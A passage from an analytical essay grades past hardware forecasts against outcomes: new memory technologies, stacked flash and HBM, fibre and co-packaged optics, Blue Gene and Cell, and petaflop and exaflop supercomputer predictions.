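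Micron left the 3D XPoint business in 2021, and Intel announced in 2022 that it would wind down its own 3D XPoint products, writing off $559 million of inventory. 3D XPoint was cheaper but slower than DRAM, and faster but much more expensive than flash. Manufacturers had to pattern each layer separately, so adding layers did little to reduce the cost per bit. It also never sold in large enough volumes to pay for much improvement.

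**Resistive memory** grew partly out of the failure of HP's molecules. If the titanium electrode was causing the switching, the obvious next step was to leave out the molecules. In *The missing memristor found* (2008), Strukov, Williams and colleagues described a film of titanium dioxide between platinum electrodes. Part of the film lacks some of its oxygen and conducts well. If that part has thickness $w$ and the whole film has thickness $D$, the resistance is

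$$R = R_{\text{on}}\frac{w}{D}+R_{\text{off}}\left(1-\frac{w}{D}\right)$$

Current pushes the oxygen gaps through the film, which changes $w$, and $w$ keeps its value when the current stops. The device therefore stores a record of how much charge has passed through it. Leon Chua predicted a circuit element with this property in 1971 and named it the memristor.

In 2010 HP and the memory maker Hynix agreed to develop memristor chips, and HP soon expected a replacement for flash in 2013, but it never shipped one. Panasonic began producing microcontrollers with resistive memory in 2013, three years later than the ITRS's 2003 estimate of about 2010, and other companies have since adopted it for small memories on larger chips.

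### Stacking flash and DRAM

Flash memory also became hard to shrink, because by about 15 nm a cell held so few electrons that losing a handful could change its data. Manufacturers responded by stacking cells vertically. They deposit dozens or hundreds of thin layers, etch narrow holes through many of them at once, and line each hole with a material that traps charge. A cell forms wherever a hole passes through a layer, so one patterning step makes many layers of cells, which wasn't possible with 3D XPoint.

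Samsung began mass-producing stacked flash in 2013 with 24 layers. SK hynix reached 321 layers in late 2024, and in August 2025 it began producing a 2 Tbit chip with the same number of layers. Chips of this generation store more than 20 Gbit per square millimetre, or 2,000 Gbit per square centimetre. The molecular cell that the ITRS projected in 2001 was 0.004 square microns, or 25 Gbit per square centimetre. Stacked flash is about 80 times as dense, even though each of its cells is roughly 12 times as large in area. Researchers had been trying to make the smallest possible cell in a single layer, but adding layers cheaply turned out to matter more.

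DRAM makers stack whole chips instead, in what they call high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Thousands of vertical connections run through the chips, and the stack sits right next to the processor. Because the wires are so short, there can be far more of them. Bandwidth in bytes per second is

$$\frac{\text{data wires}\times\text{bits per second on each}}{8}$$

An ordinary DDR5 memory channel has 64 data wires. At 6.4 Gbit per second per wire, for example, it carries 51 GB per second. An HBM4 stack, under the 2025 standard, has 2,048 data wires at up to 8 Gbit per second each, or up to about 2,000 GB per second in total.

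Memory bandwidth matters for AI because a chip running a large model must read the model's parameters from memory again and again, and often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The first graphics card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from AMD in 2015, had a bandwidth of 0.5 TB per second and held 4 GB. Nvidia's top AI chip of 2025, Blackwell Ultra, has 8 TB per second and 288 GB. Its 2026 successor, Rubin, has the same capacity and about 22 TB per second. Bandwidth per processor grew about 43-fold in eleven years, or 41% a year, while the density of DRAM doubled only about once a decade.

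The 2001 ITRS did include stacking, but under new architectures rather than new memories, so a forecaster who looked only at the table of candidate memories would have missed it. It listed heat removal, difficult testing and a lack of design tools as the main obstacles to stacking.

### How many candidates succeeded?

The 2001 table listed five families of candidate memory. The comparison below is based on whether anyone sold each one as a standard product by 2016, which is a looser test than the roadmap's usual rule of two manufacturers and 10,000 units a month.

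| Candidate | Expected | First volume product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | about 2004 | 2006 | 2 years late |
| Phase-change | about 2004 | 2009 | 5 years late |
| Nano-floating-gate | after 2005 | about 2011 | Arrived |
| Single-electron | after 2007 | – | Never arrived |
| Molecular | after 2010 | – | Never arrived |

Nano-floating-gate memory is a form of flash that stores charge on many tiny crystals instead of one continuous layer. Freescale used it for the built-in memory of its microcontrollers.

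Three of the five therefore reached volume production within 15 years, but none replaced DRAM or flash. These were the three the ITRS expected soonest, and the two it had marked as already in development arrived first. The table's ranking was therefore good, although its dates for the leading two were too early. ITRS (2014) fits the same broad pattern, with magnetic and phase-change memory classed as "Prototypical" and molecular memory still under "Emerging".

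The number of publications on each candidate was a poor guide to which would succeed. The ITRS counted journal articles from 2001 to mid-2003 and found 43 on molecular memory and 40 on single-electron memory, both of which failed, but only three each on phase-change and resistive memory, which were among the successes. This is partly because companies publish less once a technology moves from research into development, as phase-change memory had.

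Five cases are too few to give a precise success rate. If they were independent draws, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of reaching volume production would run from about 15% to 95%, and the chance of replacing existing memory could be as high as 52%. They weren't independent, since all five faced the same improving competitors. The ITRS also called its list an incomplete sample and had chosen ideas that already looked attractive, so the success rate for all memory research is probably much lower. The rate also depends on how the cases are counted. The table split magnetic memory into two types, only one of which succeeded, and counting them separately gives three successes out of six.

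The 2021 essay on AI hardware made a related mistake. Its writer later admitted to having underestimated how often new nanotechnologies fail and overestimated how much it helps to have ten possible solutions to one problem. But the failure of every candidate to replace DRAM or flash did less harm to forecasts of computing power than it might seem. Someone who predicted in 2001 that molecular memory would deliver 25 Gbit per square centimetre after 2010 was wrong about the technology, but the predicted density was far below what storage chips reached by 2025.

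## Photonic networks and optical links between chips

Around 2000, people who expected light to replace electricity often treated three forecasts as one: that long-distance fibre would carry far more data, that networks would switch light without converting it to electrical signals, and that light would replace copper wires between chips or inside them. Fibre gained most of the expected capacity, but late, and investors badly overestimated demand. All-optical switching of internet traffic never happened. Optical links reached the packages of network switch chips in volume only in 2026, about twenty years later than forecast.

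### How one fibre carries many signals

An optical fibre is a thread of glass that carries data as rapid changes in laser light. Early systems sent a single colour of light. Every few tens of kilometres, equipment converted the fading light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it on with a new laser, so the speed of the electronics limited how fast the fibre could carry data. Chraplyvy, of Bell Labs, dates this era from 1977 to about 1993.

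Two inventions removed that limit. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends light from many lasers, each at a slightly different wavelength, down the same fibre and separates them at the far end. The erbium-doped amplifier is a short piece of fibre containing erbium, a rare-earth element that a small laser charges with energy. When a signal passes through, the erbium releases that energy as more light of the same wavelength, so one amplifier strengthens dozens of channels without electronics.

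Lightwave's *Three decades of innovation* dates the first 16-channel system, from the start-up Ciena, to March 1996. It carried 40 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 2.5 Gb/s per channel.

### Forecasts of fibre capacity

George Gilder, an American writer with a popular investment newsletter, made the best-known forecasts. In *Dark Fibers and Free Bandwidth* (1993), he predicted "a 25-trillion-hertz all-optical network by the turn of the century". Glass carries light well over a range of frequencies roughly 25 trillion hertz wide, which at one bit per hertz would give 25 trillion bits a second (25 Tb/s) per fibre.

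Fibres carried much less in 2000. The book chapter *Implications for the Long Distance Network*, which uses traffic figures from the end of that year, puts widely deployed systems at about 0.8 Tb/s per fibre and predicts 10 Tb/s within a few years. By about 2010 manufacturers were selling 8.8 Tb/s systems (88 channels of 100 Gb/s), and around 2016 they passed 25 Tb/s on shorter routes. The chapter's forecast was therefore too early by a few years, and Gilder's by about sixteen.

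The capacity also came from a different source than Gilder expected. Claude Shannon's formula for the most data a noisy channel can carry gives, for a fibre,

$$C = 2B\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$$

where $B$ is the range of frequencies in use, SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power, and the 2 is there because light has two independent polarisations. Erbium amplifiers cover about 4.5 trillion hertz. With an SNR of 6, that is enough for 25 Tb/s, using less than a fifth of Gilder's range.

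Getting several bits out of each hertz took fast electronics. Gilder (1997) wrote in *Fiber Keeps Its Promise* that electronics seemed to have "topped out" at 2.5 Gb/s per wavelength, though the same article described MCI installing four 10 Gb/s channels on one fibre. In a 2007 trial with Verizon, Bell Labs sent 100 Gb/s over a live link in Florida, when networks used 10 or 40 Gb/s. By 2016, a single chip could do all the signal processing for a 100 Gb/s channel, according to IEEE ComSoc's *2016 OCP Summit* (2016). By 2024, some equipment could send 1.6 Tb/s on one wavelength.

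Gilder's 2000 book *Telecosm* said it was already practical for one cable to carry 8.6 million Gb/s, using 864 fibres that each carried a thousand wavelengths at 10 Gb/s per wavelength. Waynedale News' *History of Fiber Optics* reprints the passage. Carriers instead settled on around a hundred wavelengths per fibre and made each wavelength much faster.

### Traffic forecasts and the crash

In 1997 Gilder also predicted that the total bandwidth of communications systems would triple every year for 25 years. Others believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, an even faster rate. Gilder's *The Twenty Laws of the Telecosm* repeats a version of this claim for business traffic on UUNet, a large internet carrier.

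Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) checked the claim in *Growth of the Internet*. Traffic had grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, but before and after those years it roughly doubled each year. They estimated US traffic at 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000, which means it grew a little over eightfold in three years.

| Assumed growth from the end of 1997 | Growth over three years | Ratio error for 2000 |
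|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 8× | about 1 |
| Tripling every year | 27× | about 3 |
| Doubling every four months | 512× | about 60 |
| Doubling every three months | 4,096× | about 500 |

Gilder's forecast concerned bandwidth, which can grow faster than traffic, so the comparison in the second row is a little unfair. The errors in the last two rows are inexcusable. Hardly anyone had done the arithmetic, but Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have reached about 5 megabits a second, day and night, for every American internet user by the end of 2000.

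New capacity also didn't always fill up immediately, contrary to another popular belief. When JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic link in May 1998, it reported brisk use and "suppressed demand" in a press release. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily figures and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, so the link went from almost 60% full to about a third full.

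Carriers built networks for the mythical growth rate. WDM added to the excess capacity because it let them multiply the capacity of fibre already in the ground by changing the equipment at its ends. The crash came when investors realised that capacity far exceeded traffic. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom, which owned UUNet, filed in July.

Coffman and Odlyzko thought traffic could keep doubling every year until 2010. US traffic would then have exceeded 20 million terabytes a month, but it was actually several million, so even the sceptics' estimate was probably about five times too high. Later, the worry was instead that traffic would outgrow what fibres can carry. Winzer, a fibre researcher, reviews ways to avoid this "capacity crunch".

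### Why routers still use electronics

Gilder sometimes used "all-optical" for networks in which only the amplification is done without electronics, and carriers had those by the mid-1990s. The more ambitious idea was to direct the data without electronics too. In a 1993 magazine interview archived by Elon University, Gilder predicted that "instead of switching, we'll broadcast on fiber optic", with users tuning in to a wavelength as they tune a radio.

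Engineers at Bellcore, the research company of the regional US phone companies, told Gilder that this was a fantasy. They argued that picking one wavelength out of many was no simpler than picking a time slot out of an electronic stream, and that electronic switches were improving faster than optical ones. Bellcore was right about switching, although Gilder recounted the objection in 1997 as an example of experts being proved wrong.

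An internet router reads the address on each packet of data, looks it up in a table with hundreds of thousands of entries, and holds the packet if the outgoing link is busy. Light is poorly suited to these tasks. Beams of light pass through each other almost without effect. This lets many wavelengths share a fibre, but it makes it hard to control one beam with another the way a transistor's gate voltage controls a current.

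Light is also hard to store. The usual way to delay it is to send it through more fibre, where it travels about 200,000 km a second. At 100 Gb/s, a 1,500-byte packet lasts 120 nanoseconds and takes up 24 metres of fibre. Holding one millisecond of traffic takes 200 km of fibre, and the data comes out after a fixed delay, even if the output port is busy. The same data, 12.5 megabytes, fills less than 1% of a 16 Gbit DRAM chip.

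Carriers used electronic routers to handle packets and optical switches to redirect whole wavelengths. The optical switches leave each wavelength's path in place for minutes or months, so they don't need memory or have to read addresses. *Growth in the “New Economy”* mentions an optical switch due in December 2000 that would handle 256 channels of 40 Gb/s. This was probably Lucent's LambdaRouter, which steered light with tiny mirrors. Lucent dropped it within about two years. Smaller wavelength switches spread through phone networks during the 2000s, and since 2020 Google has used mirror switches to connect its AI processors. Nobody uses optical switching to route ordinary internet packets.

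### Light inside the chip

The case for optics on a chip began with delays in electrical wires. As manufacturers shrink a wire's cross-section, its resistance rises and signals take longer to cross it. The ITRS's *Interconnect* (2007) projected that at a 35 nm node a signal would need about 250 picoseconds to cross 1 mm of wire, compared with 1 picosecond to switch a transistor. Delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length, so 10 mm of unbroken wire would take 25,000 picoseconds. Designers can cut this to about 2,500, plus some overhead, by placing a repeater, an amplifying circuit, after every millimetre, but repeaters take up space and power.

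The ITRS's *Interconnect* (2001) concluded that even the best metal wires could not meet the roadmap's needs for signals that cross a whole chip. It predicted that the industry would start using at least one alternative within five years: optics, microwaves, stacked chips, or wires routed through the chip's package. *Interconnect* (2003) repeated this prediction almost word for word, as did the 2007 edition, which left out microwaves.

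| Edition | Implied deadline | View of on-chip optics |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2006 | "a primary option" |
| 2003 | 2008 | "a possible option" |
| 2007 | 2012 | "not yet sufficiently mature" to schedule |

Successive editions of the ITRS kept the deadline five years away while rating optics as less promising. The prediction was also easy to meet, since any one of the listed alternatives was enough. Around 2011, chip makers began connecting chips through a layer of silicon in the package, and stacked memory followed, so the 2007 version came true without optics, and optical wiring within a processor has never arrived.

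One obstacle to optical links is that silicon emits light very inefficiently, so a laser needs another material, such as indium phosphide. In 2003 the ITRS listed the missing components as a cheap laser, modulator (which switches the light on and off) and detector, all compatible with ordinary chipmaking. Designers also found ways to reduce the need for long wires. The 2007 edition gives multicore processors as an example, because each core can do most of its work locally.

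*On-Chip Optical Interconnect Roadmap* (Haurylau, Chen and colleagues, 2006), written by researchers outside the ITRS, used the ITRS as its reference for the performance optical links would have to reach. Any error in the ITRS projections for ordinary chips could therefore carry over into the paper's targets.

### Light between chips

Optical links between chips looked easier. In a May 2001 seminar, Levi (2001), an optics researcher at the University of Southern California, argued that optical bandwidth was growing faster than processor clock speeds. Levi also advised Primarion, a start-up founded by Bill Pohlman, who had led the design of Intel's 8086 processor. That October, in *Overcoming the Barriers to 10Ghz Processors*, Pohlman (2001) told a conference of chip designers that a 10 GHz processor would be available in 2005. It would need 30 gigabytes of data per second, he said, preferably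 delivered through optical links in the processor's package. Pohlman also expected circuit boards with printed channels for light within five years.

The argument against copper was that it needed too many pins. A 30 GB/s connection at 2.5 Gb/s per pair of pins needs 96 pairs, or 192 pins, and a controller chip with eight such connections needs about 1,600. Pohlman argued that making each pair faster would not help, because a signal that could travel 24 inches across a circuit board at 2.5 GHz would travel about a thousandth as far, or 0.6 mm, at 10 GHz. Later in the talk, Pohlman put the distance at about a centimetre.

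Copper did far better than either figure. A 2007 Ethernet standard specified 10 Gb/s over a metre of circuit board, a hundred times the more generous estimate. Processors didn't need optics either. Intel's fastest Core i7 of 2008 had 25.6 GB/s to memory and another 25.6 GB/s to the rest of the computer, all over copper. It ran at about a third of the clock speed Pohlman expected. Infineon bought Primarion in 2008 for its other product, technology for delivering power to chips.

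Intel pursued optics for longer. In 2004 it announced a silicon modulator that ran at 1 GHz, about fifty times as fast as earlier ones. In 2006 Intel and the University of California, Santa Barbara, bonded indium phosphide to silicon to make a laser. In 2009 Intel demonstrated Light Peak, an optical cable for personal computers, but the product used copper when it went on sale as Thunderbolt in 2011. Intel's first silicon photonics products for data centres, which arrived in 2016, were modules for linking equipment across a building, not for linking chips on a board.

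### Why copper lasted

An optical link has to turn an electrical signal into light and back again, which costs nearly the same energy whether the light travels a centimetre or a hundred metres. The energy for a copper link rises with distance. If copper uses $a + bL$ per bit over a distance $L$, and optics uses a fixed amount $E$, optics saves energy only beyond

$$L^* = \frac{E-a}{b}$$

Pohlman called the cost of conversion the main barrier and expected conversion to become "almost free", but its cost fell more slowly than that. Meanwhile, engineers kept reducing $b$ by adding circuits that reverse a wire's predictable distortion, error correction that tolerates a noisier signal, and signalling with four voltage levels, which sends two bits at a time. Pohlman had dismissed such multilevel schemes as merely delaying the need for a new medium. That was correct, but the delay lasted about two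 decades. The ITRS's *Outside System Connectivity* (2015) still expected electrical links to keep improving.

Lasers were another problem because they wear out faster when hot, and a processor package is one of the hottest places in a computer. A technician can replace a plug-in module in minutes if its laser fails, but if a laser fails inside the package of an expensive chip, the owner may lose the whole chip.

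Packaging was expensive too. The core of a long-distance fibre is about 9 microns across, so a manufacturer has to line it up with the chip to within about a micron, far more precisely than an ordinary solder joint requires. Suppliers needed large orders to bring these costs down, but customers wouldn't place them until costs fell.

A few customers accepted the costs earlier. IBM's 2011 Power 775 supercomputer had optical transmitters and receivers mounted on the same module as its network chip, but the design did not spread to ordinary servers.

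### Co-packaged optics in 2026

AI clusters changed the economics, because thousands of processors exchange data constantly while training one model. In Chen's (2026) interview, *Nvidia exec on progress of CPO production and pluggable optics*, Nvidia's head of networking, Gilad Shainer, said the unit of computing is now the whole data centre rather than a single server.

In a conventional network switch, electrical signals cross a circuit board to plug-in modules at the front, which convert them to light. At high speeds, the signals degrade on the way. The circuits that repair them use extra power on every link, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *MTN’s best of 2026, no.10* (2026). Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the conversion into the switch chip's package, centimetres or less from the chip. The chip still directs the traffic electronically.

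Manufacturers' own figures can be used to compare energy per bit, measured in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). A link that uses 1 pJ per bit draws one watt for every terabit per second it carries.

| Link | Power and data rate | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in module, according to Nvidia | 30 W at 1.6 Tb/s | 19 pJ |
| Nvidia CPO, as announced in 2025 | 9 W at 1.6 Tb/s | 5.6 pJ |
| Broadcom CPO (Bailly switch) | 5.5 W at 0.8 Tb/s | 6.9 pJ |
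| Nvidia copper link between neighbouring chips | – | 1.3 pJ |

One of Nvidia's new switches has 128 ports of 800 Gb/s, or 102.4 Tb/s in total, according to 张's *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*. Its optics would use about 1.9 kW as plug-in modules, or about 0.6 kW as co-packaged optics (CPO), based on Nvidia's 2025 figure. Nvidia keeps the lasers in separate units that each feed several optical circuits, which cuts the number of lasers by 75%. In 2007 the ITRS had described this arrangement as one of two main options, for much the same reason: it keeps the lasers' power off the chip. Design & Reuse's *Optical chip-to-chip connections advance* had also reported that designers were close to agreeing that manufacturers should make the optical parts separately and attach them afterwards, as Nvidia does.

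Nvidia unveiled its CPO switches in March 2025. The cloud company Lambda was unpacking its first ones in June 2026, according to TechNews' *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* (2026). Nvidia announced full production of the Ethernet model on 14 August, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达官宣CPO交换机全面量产！硅光新时代来了？* (2026). *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 16 November Lambda and Nvidia announced a cluster in Quebec with more than 10,000 GPUs, which they call the first large deployment of CPO for production AI work.

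The benefits are smaller than the headline figures suggest. ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X* (2026) reports up to five times better energy efficiency, up to fifteen times better reliability, and delays about 4% shorter at rack level. The efficiency figure covers only the network. TechNews puts the saving at 3 kW per rack. A rack of 72 of these GPUs draws well over 100 kW, so if the saving refers to those racks, it is 2 or 3% of their power. The reliability figure comes from the companies selling the equipment, and a cluster announced in November hasn't run long enough to confirm it.

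Supply is limited as well. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* cites the analyst firm TrendForce, which says that optical component yields, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging could all hold back growth. Broadcom was still shipping its Bailly switch only in limited numbers.

Inside each of Lambda's racks, copper cables still connect the 72 GPUs. Each GPU sends 7.2 Tb/s over them. With a plug-in module at both ends of every link, at 19 pJ per bit, optics would add

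$$72 \times 7.2 \times 2 \times 19 \approx 19{,}700\ \text{W}$$

to the rack. Nvidia's chief executive gave about the same figure, 20 kW, in 2024 to explain why an earlier rack with the same links used copper.

### Early or wrong?

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Tb/s per fibre | 2000 | About 16 years late |
| Networks without electronic switching | 2000 | Never arrived |
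| Optical links in a processor's package | 2005 | In switches, 21 years late; not yet standard in processors |
| Light channels printed in circuit boards | 2006 | Never arrived in volume |
| Optical wiring within a processor | 2006, as one of several options | Never arrived |

Two of these forecasts named a technology that succeeded one or two decades later, and both were roughly right about the physics. The others came from the same people, or people with similar expertise, and rested on arguments that seemed just as good in 2001. Fibre capacity and co-packaged optics eventually arrived, but a forecaster can't assume from this that another late technology will too.

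The optical links that succeeded late didn't have to replace copper everywhere at once. Optics replaced copper first over hundreds of kilometres, then between racks, and then over the last few centimetres to a switch chip, each time at the distance where copper had become more expensive. Pohlman and the ITRS instead estimated when copper would fail and assumed that optics would be ready by then. They underestimated copper, but this did little harm to computing because copper kept carrying the data.

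## Cellular architectures and the turn to parallel chips

Around 2000, engineers used the word "cellular" for several unrelated plans to build computers out of many small, identical parts. IBM used it for Blue Gene, a supercomputer that would have about a million simple processors with memory beside them. Sony, Toshiba and IBM named their games console chip Cell. The ITRS chapters on research devices covered two kinds of circuit array, quantum-dot cellular automata and cellular nonlinear networks. The people behind these plans correctly expected computers to get faster by doing more things at once, but most of the gain came from GPUs, which the forecasts of the time barely mentioned.

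### Blue Gene

In December 1999 IBM announced that it would spend $100 million over five years on a computer capable of a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, mainly to simulate how proteins fold. The computer would be about 500 times as fast as any existing machine. In *Blue Gene*, a post to the Extropy list, Clark (1999) estimated that Moore's law would take 15 years to produce the same gain.

The plan called for 1,048,576 processors, 32 to a chip, each performing about a billion floating-point operations a second. Prickett Morgan reported that each chip would measure about 20 mm on a side and include 16 megabytes of memory, and that IBM would have to give up processors to fit more memory. IBM wanted the memory on the same chip because processors sat idle for long periods waiting for data. In 2001 Gelsinger noted that a processor could execute hundreds of instructions in the time it took to read once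 from main memory, up from a few in earlier designs.

In *Evaluation of a Multithreaded Architecture for Cellular Computing*, Caşcaval, Castaños and colleagues describe Cyclops, a later version of the design that puts 128 very simple processors on one chip running at 500 MHz. Every four processors share a floating-point unit, so when one waits for data, the other three can keep the unit busy. With 32 of these units, each doing a multiplication and an addition per cycle, the chip would reach 32 billion FLOP/s. Each chip is a "cell", and IBM could connect thousands of them in a regular pattern. In an abstract reprinted by Architosh (2002), IBM argues that this approach would make better use of a billion transistors than one very elaborate processor would.

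The first machine IBM delivered, Blue Gene/L, was more conventional. It had two ordinary low-power processor cores on each chip, kept most of its memory on separate chips, and ran programs in standard languages. IBM still used many slow processors but had mostly dropped the idea of putting memory beside them.

When the five years ended in December 2004, the largest Blue Gene/L had a peak speed of about 92 teraflops (trillion FLOP/s), so the ratio error was about 11. IBM says the full machine, completed in 2005, ran 280 trillion operations a second on 131,000 processors. By June 2008 an expanded version had reached 478 teraflops and its successor, Blue Gene/P, had reached 450, according to HPCwire's *The View from the Top* (2008). *Overview of the IBM Blue Gene/P project* says the design could scale to 3.56 petaflops. The largest Blue Gene/P built had a peak of one petaflop, in 2009, so Blue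 Gene reached its target more than four years late.

Another IBM machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached a petaflop first. TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations, and its *June 2008* (2008) reported that Roadrunner had reached 1.026 petaflops. A Japanese machine, MDGRAPE-3, had reached a nominal petaflop in 2006, but its chips could calculate little except the forces between particles.

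None of these machines solved protein folding, the problem IBM had chosen for Blue Gene. The best-known advance came in 2020 from AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds.

### The Cell processor

Most of Roadrunner's speed came from a chip derived from Cell. Sony, Toshiba and IBM had started the Cell project in March 2001 with a five-year plan, and press reports said the chip would perform a trillion operations a second. It went on sale in the PlayStation 3 in November 2006, roughly on schedule.

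Cell has one ordinary processor core, which runs the operating system and hands out work, and eight simpler cores that do most of the arithmetic. Each simple core works on four 32-bit numbers at once and can do a multiplication and an addition on each of them per cycle. At 3.2 GHz the eight cores have a peak of

$$8 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3.2 \approx 205\ \text{billion FLOP/s}$$

The forecast date was about right, but the forecast speed was five times too high. The actual speed was still more than twice the peak speed of Intel's first four-core desktop chip, which came out the same month.

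Programmers found that peak very hard to reach. Each simple core could work directly only on data in its own 256-kilobyte memory, which also held its program. An ordinary processor copies data into its fast memory automatically, but a Cell programmer had to write instructions for every transfer and schedule them so that new data arrived before the core ran out of work. The chip's main memory supplied 25.6 GB/s, or 6.4 billion 32-bit numbers a second. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a program had to use each number in 32 operations before discarding it. Multiplying matrices in blocks of 64 by 64 takes 64 operations for every number read, so it could run close to full speed, but many other programs couldn't.

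Roadrunner posed another difficulty for programmers. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* describes it as a hybrid of ordinary AMD processors and an improved version of the PlayStation's Cell chip. The Cell chips supplied about 97% of the machine's peak speed, so programmers had to move almost all the heavy arithmetic onto them to benefit.

IBM dropped its planned successor to the improved chip in 2009, and Los Alamos shut down Roadrunner in 2013. The PlayStation 4, released later that year, used an AMD chip with conventional cores and a GPU.

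### Cellular automata and cellular nonlinear networks

Quantum-dot cellular automata would do logic without sending a current through transistors. Each cell is a square with a dot, a tiny region that can trap an electron, at each corner. The cell has two spare electrons, which repel each other and so settle in opposite corners. The two possible diagonals represent 0 and 1. A neighbouring cell tends to settle into the same arrangement, so a row of cells can pass a bit along. If three input cells surround a fourth, the fourth takes the majority value. Fixing one input at 0 turns this into an AND gate, and fixing it at 1 gives an OR gate.

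The main obstacle is heat. Two electrons a distance $d$ apart have an energy of

$$E = \frac{e^2}{4\pi\varepsilon d}$$

where $e$ is the electron's charge and $\varepsilon$ depends on the material. In a typical semiconductor this is about 7 thousandths of an electronvolt at 20 nm, while the random thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 thousandths. A cell of that size would lose its data unless it was extremely cold. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame demonstrated a cell in 1997, but at less than a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. A room-temperature version would need cells about the size of a molecule, which leads back to the manufacturing problems of molecular memory.

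Cellular nonlinear networks are analogue circuits for processing images, with one small circuit for each pixel. Leon Chua, who also predicted the memristor, proposed them with Lin Yang in 1988. Each cell's voltage $x$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \sum A\,y + \sum B\,u + z$$

The sums cover the cell and its eight neighbours, $u$ is the brightness of each pixel, and $y$ is each cell's output. $A$ and $B$ are sets of nine weights each and $z$ is a constant, so 19 numbers program the whole array. Different weights make the cells find edges or remove noise. The cells all settle at the same time, typically within microseconds.

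The ITRS treated quantum-dot automata and cellular nonlinear networks as research ideas and gave neither a production date, so the timing can't be graded. They can still be judged by the test applied earlier to memories, which is whether anyone sold a product by 2016. No one sold a product based on quantum-dot automata by then, and cellular nonlinear networks were sold only in a few specialised cameras. The networks' analogue circuits were imprecise, and fitting one beside every pixel limited the cameras' resolution.

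A similar calculation did become important to AI. Convolutional neural networks, which share the initials CNN, also apply one small set of weights around every pixel. They became the standard method for recognising images after 2012, but they ran on GPUs.

### Petaflop and exaflop forecasts

Forecasts of the first petaflop computer were wrong in both directions. Sterling and MacDonald (1995), in *The Proceedings of The Petaflops Frontier Workshop*, report that more than 60 experts at a 1994 meeting expected one to be possible by 2013. Sterling and Bergman (1999), in *A Design Analysis of a Hybrid Technology Multithreaded Architecture*, thought one might be only five to seven years away with superconducting logic, optical links and processors built into memory chips.

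In 2001, Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues extrapolated the TOP500 list in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing* and predicted the first petaflop machine in about 2010. Performance had been growing by a factor of 1.82 a year, the product of a factor of 1.30 from using more processors and 1.40 from using faster ones. They declined to predict the machine's architecture because the technology was changing too fast.

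The next milestone was the exaflop, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 2008 Softpedia reported that Dongarra expected an exaflop in eleven years, because the last two thousandfold gains had each taken about that long. HPCwire's *Run Up to Petaflops* (2008) gave dates from the middle to the end of the 2010s. The first exaflop machine on the TOP500 list was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in 2022.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected | Reached | Years late |
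|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 workshop | Petaflop | 2013 | 2008 | −5 |
| Sterling and Bergman, 1999 | Petaflop | 2004–2006 | 2008 | 2 to 4 |
| IBM's plan for Blue Gene, 1999 | Petaflop | 2004 | 2008 | 4 |
| Dongarra and colleagues, 2001 | Petaflop | 2010 | 2008 | −2 |
| HPCwire, 2008 | Exaflop | 2015–2020 | 2022 | 2 to 7 |
| Dongarra, 2008 | Exaflop | 2019 | 2022 | 3 |

The 2001 trend extrapolation missed by two years and the 2008 one by three. The 1999 forecasts, which relied on particular new designs, were somewhat less accurate. Roadrunner used none of the technologies that Sterling and Bergman had proposed.

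HPCwire also estimated that an exaflop machine would use 60 to 180 megawatts and have 100 to 500 million cores. Frontier used only 21 megawatts. Its official count is 8.7 million cores, but that treats a block of 64 arithmetic units on a GPU as one core. Frontier's GPUs have about 530 million of these units, so the forecast of parallelism was nearly right. The US government's target of about 20 megawatts contributed to the late date, because an exaflop machine would have used 2.3 gigawatts at Roadrunner's efficiency. The government had to wait for chips more than a hundred times as efficient.

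Growth has since slowed. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The record has only doubled since 2022, growing about 17% a year compared with the 82% that Dongarra and colleagues measured. The November 2026 list also had just 27 new systems, the fewest ever. But Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, while AI companies mostly buy computers for calculations with much shorter numbers and rarely submit those computers to the list.

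### Why many slow processors do more work per watt

Blue Gene/L's designers chose slow processors to save power. An air-cooled rack can remove only about 20 kilowatts of heat, so its performance depends on how much work its processors do per watt. Gara, Blumrich and colleagues, in *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture*, found that IBM's low-power core did 2 to 10 times as much work per watt as fast processors. They estimated that an equally fast machine with conventional processors would need 10 to 20 megawatts, while Blue Gene/L's 64 racks used under 2 megawatts.

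Part of the saving comes from voltage. Switching power is proportional to $V^2f$, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. In 2001 the ITRS gave the example of replacing one core with two that run at half the clock speed and half the voltage. Together they do the same amount of work for

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^2 \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

of the power. Real chips can't lower their voltage nearly that far. Replacing the AMD processor in Naffziger's slides, at its full 2.6 GHz, with 2.6 copies running at 1.0 GHz would save only 12% of its power.

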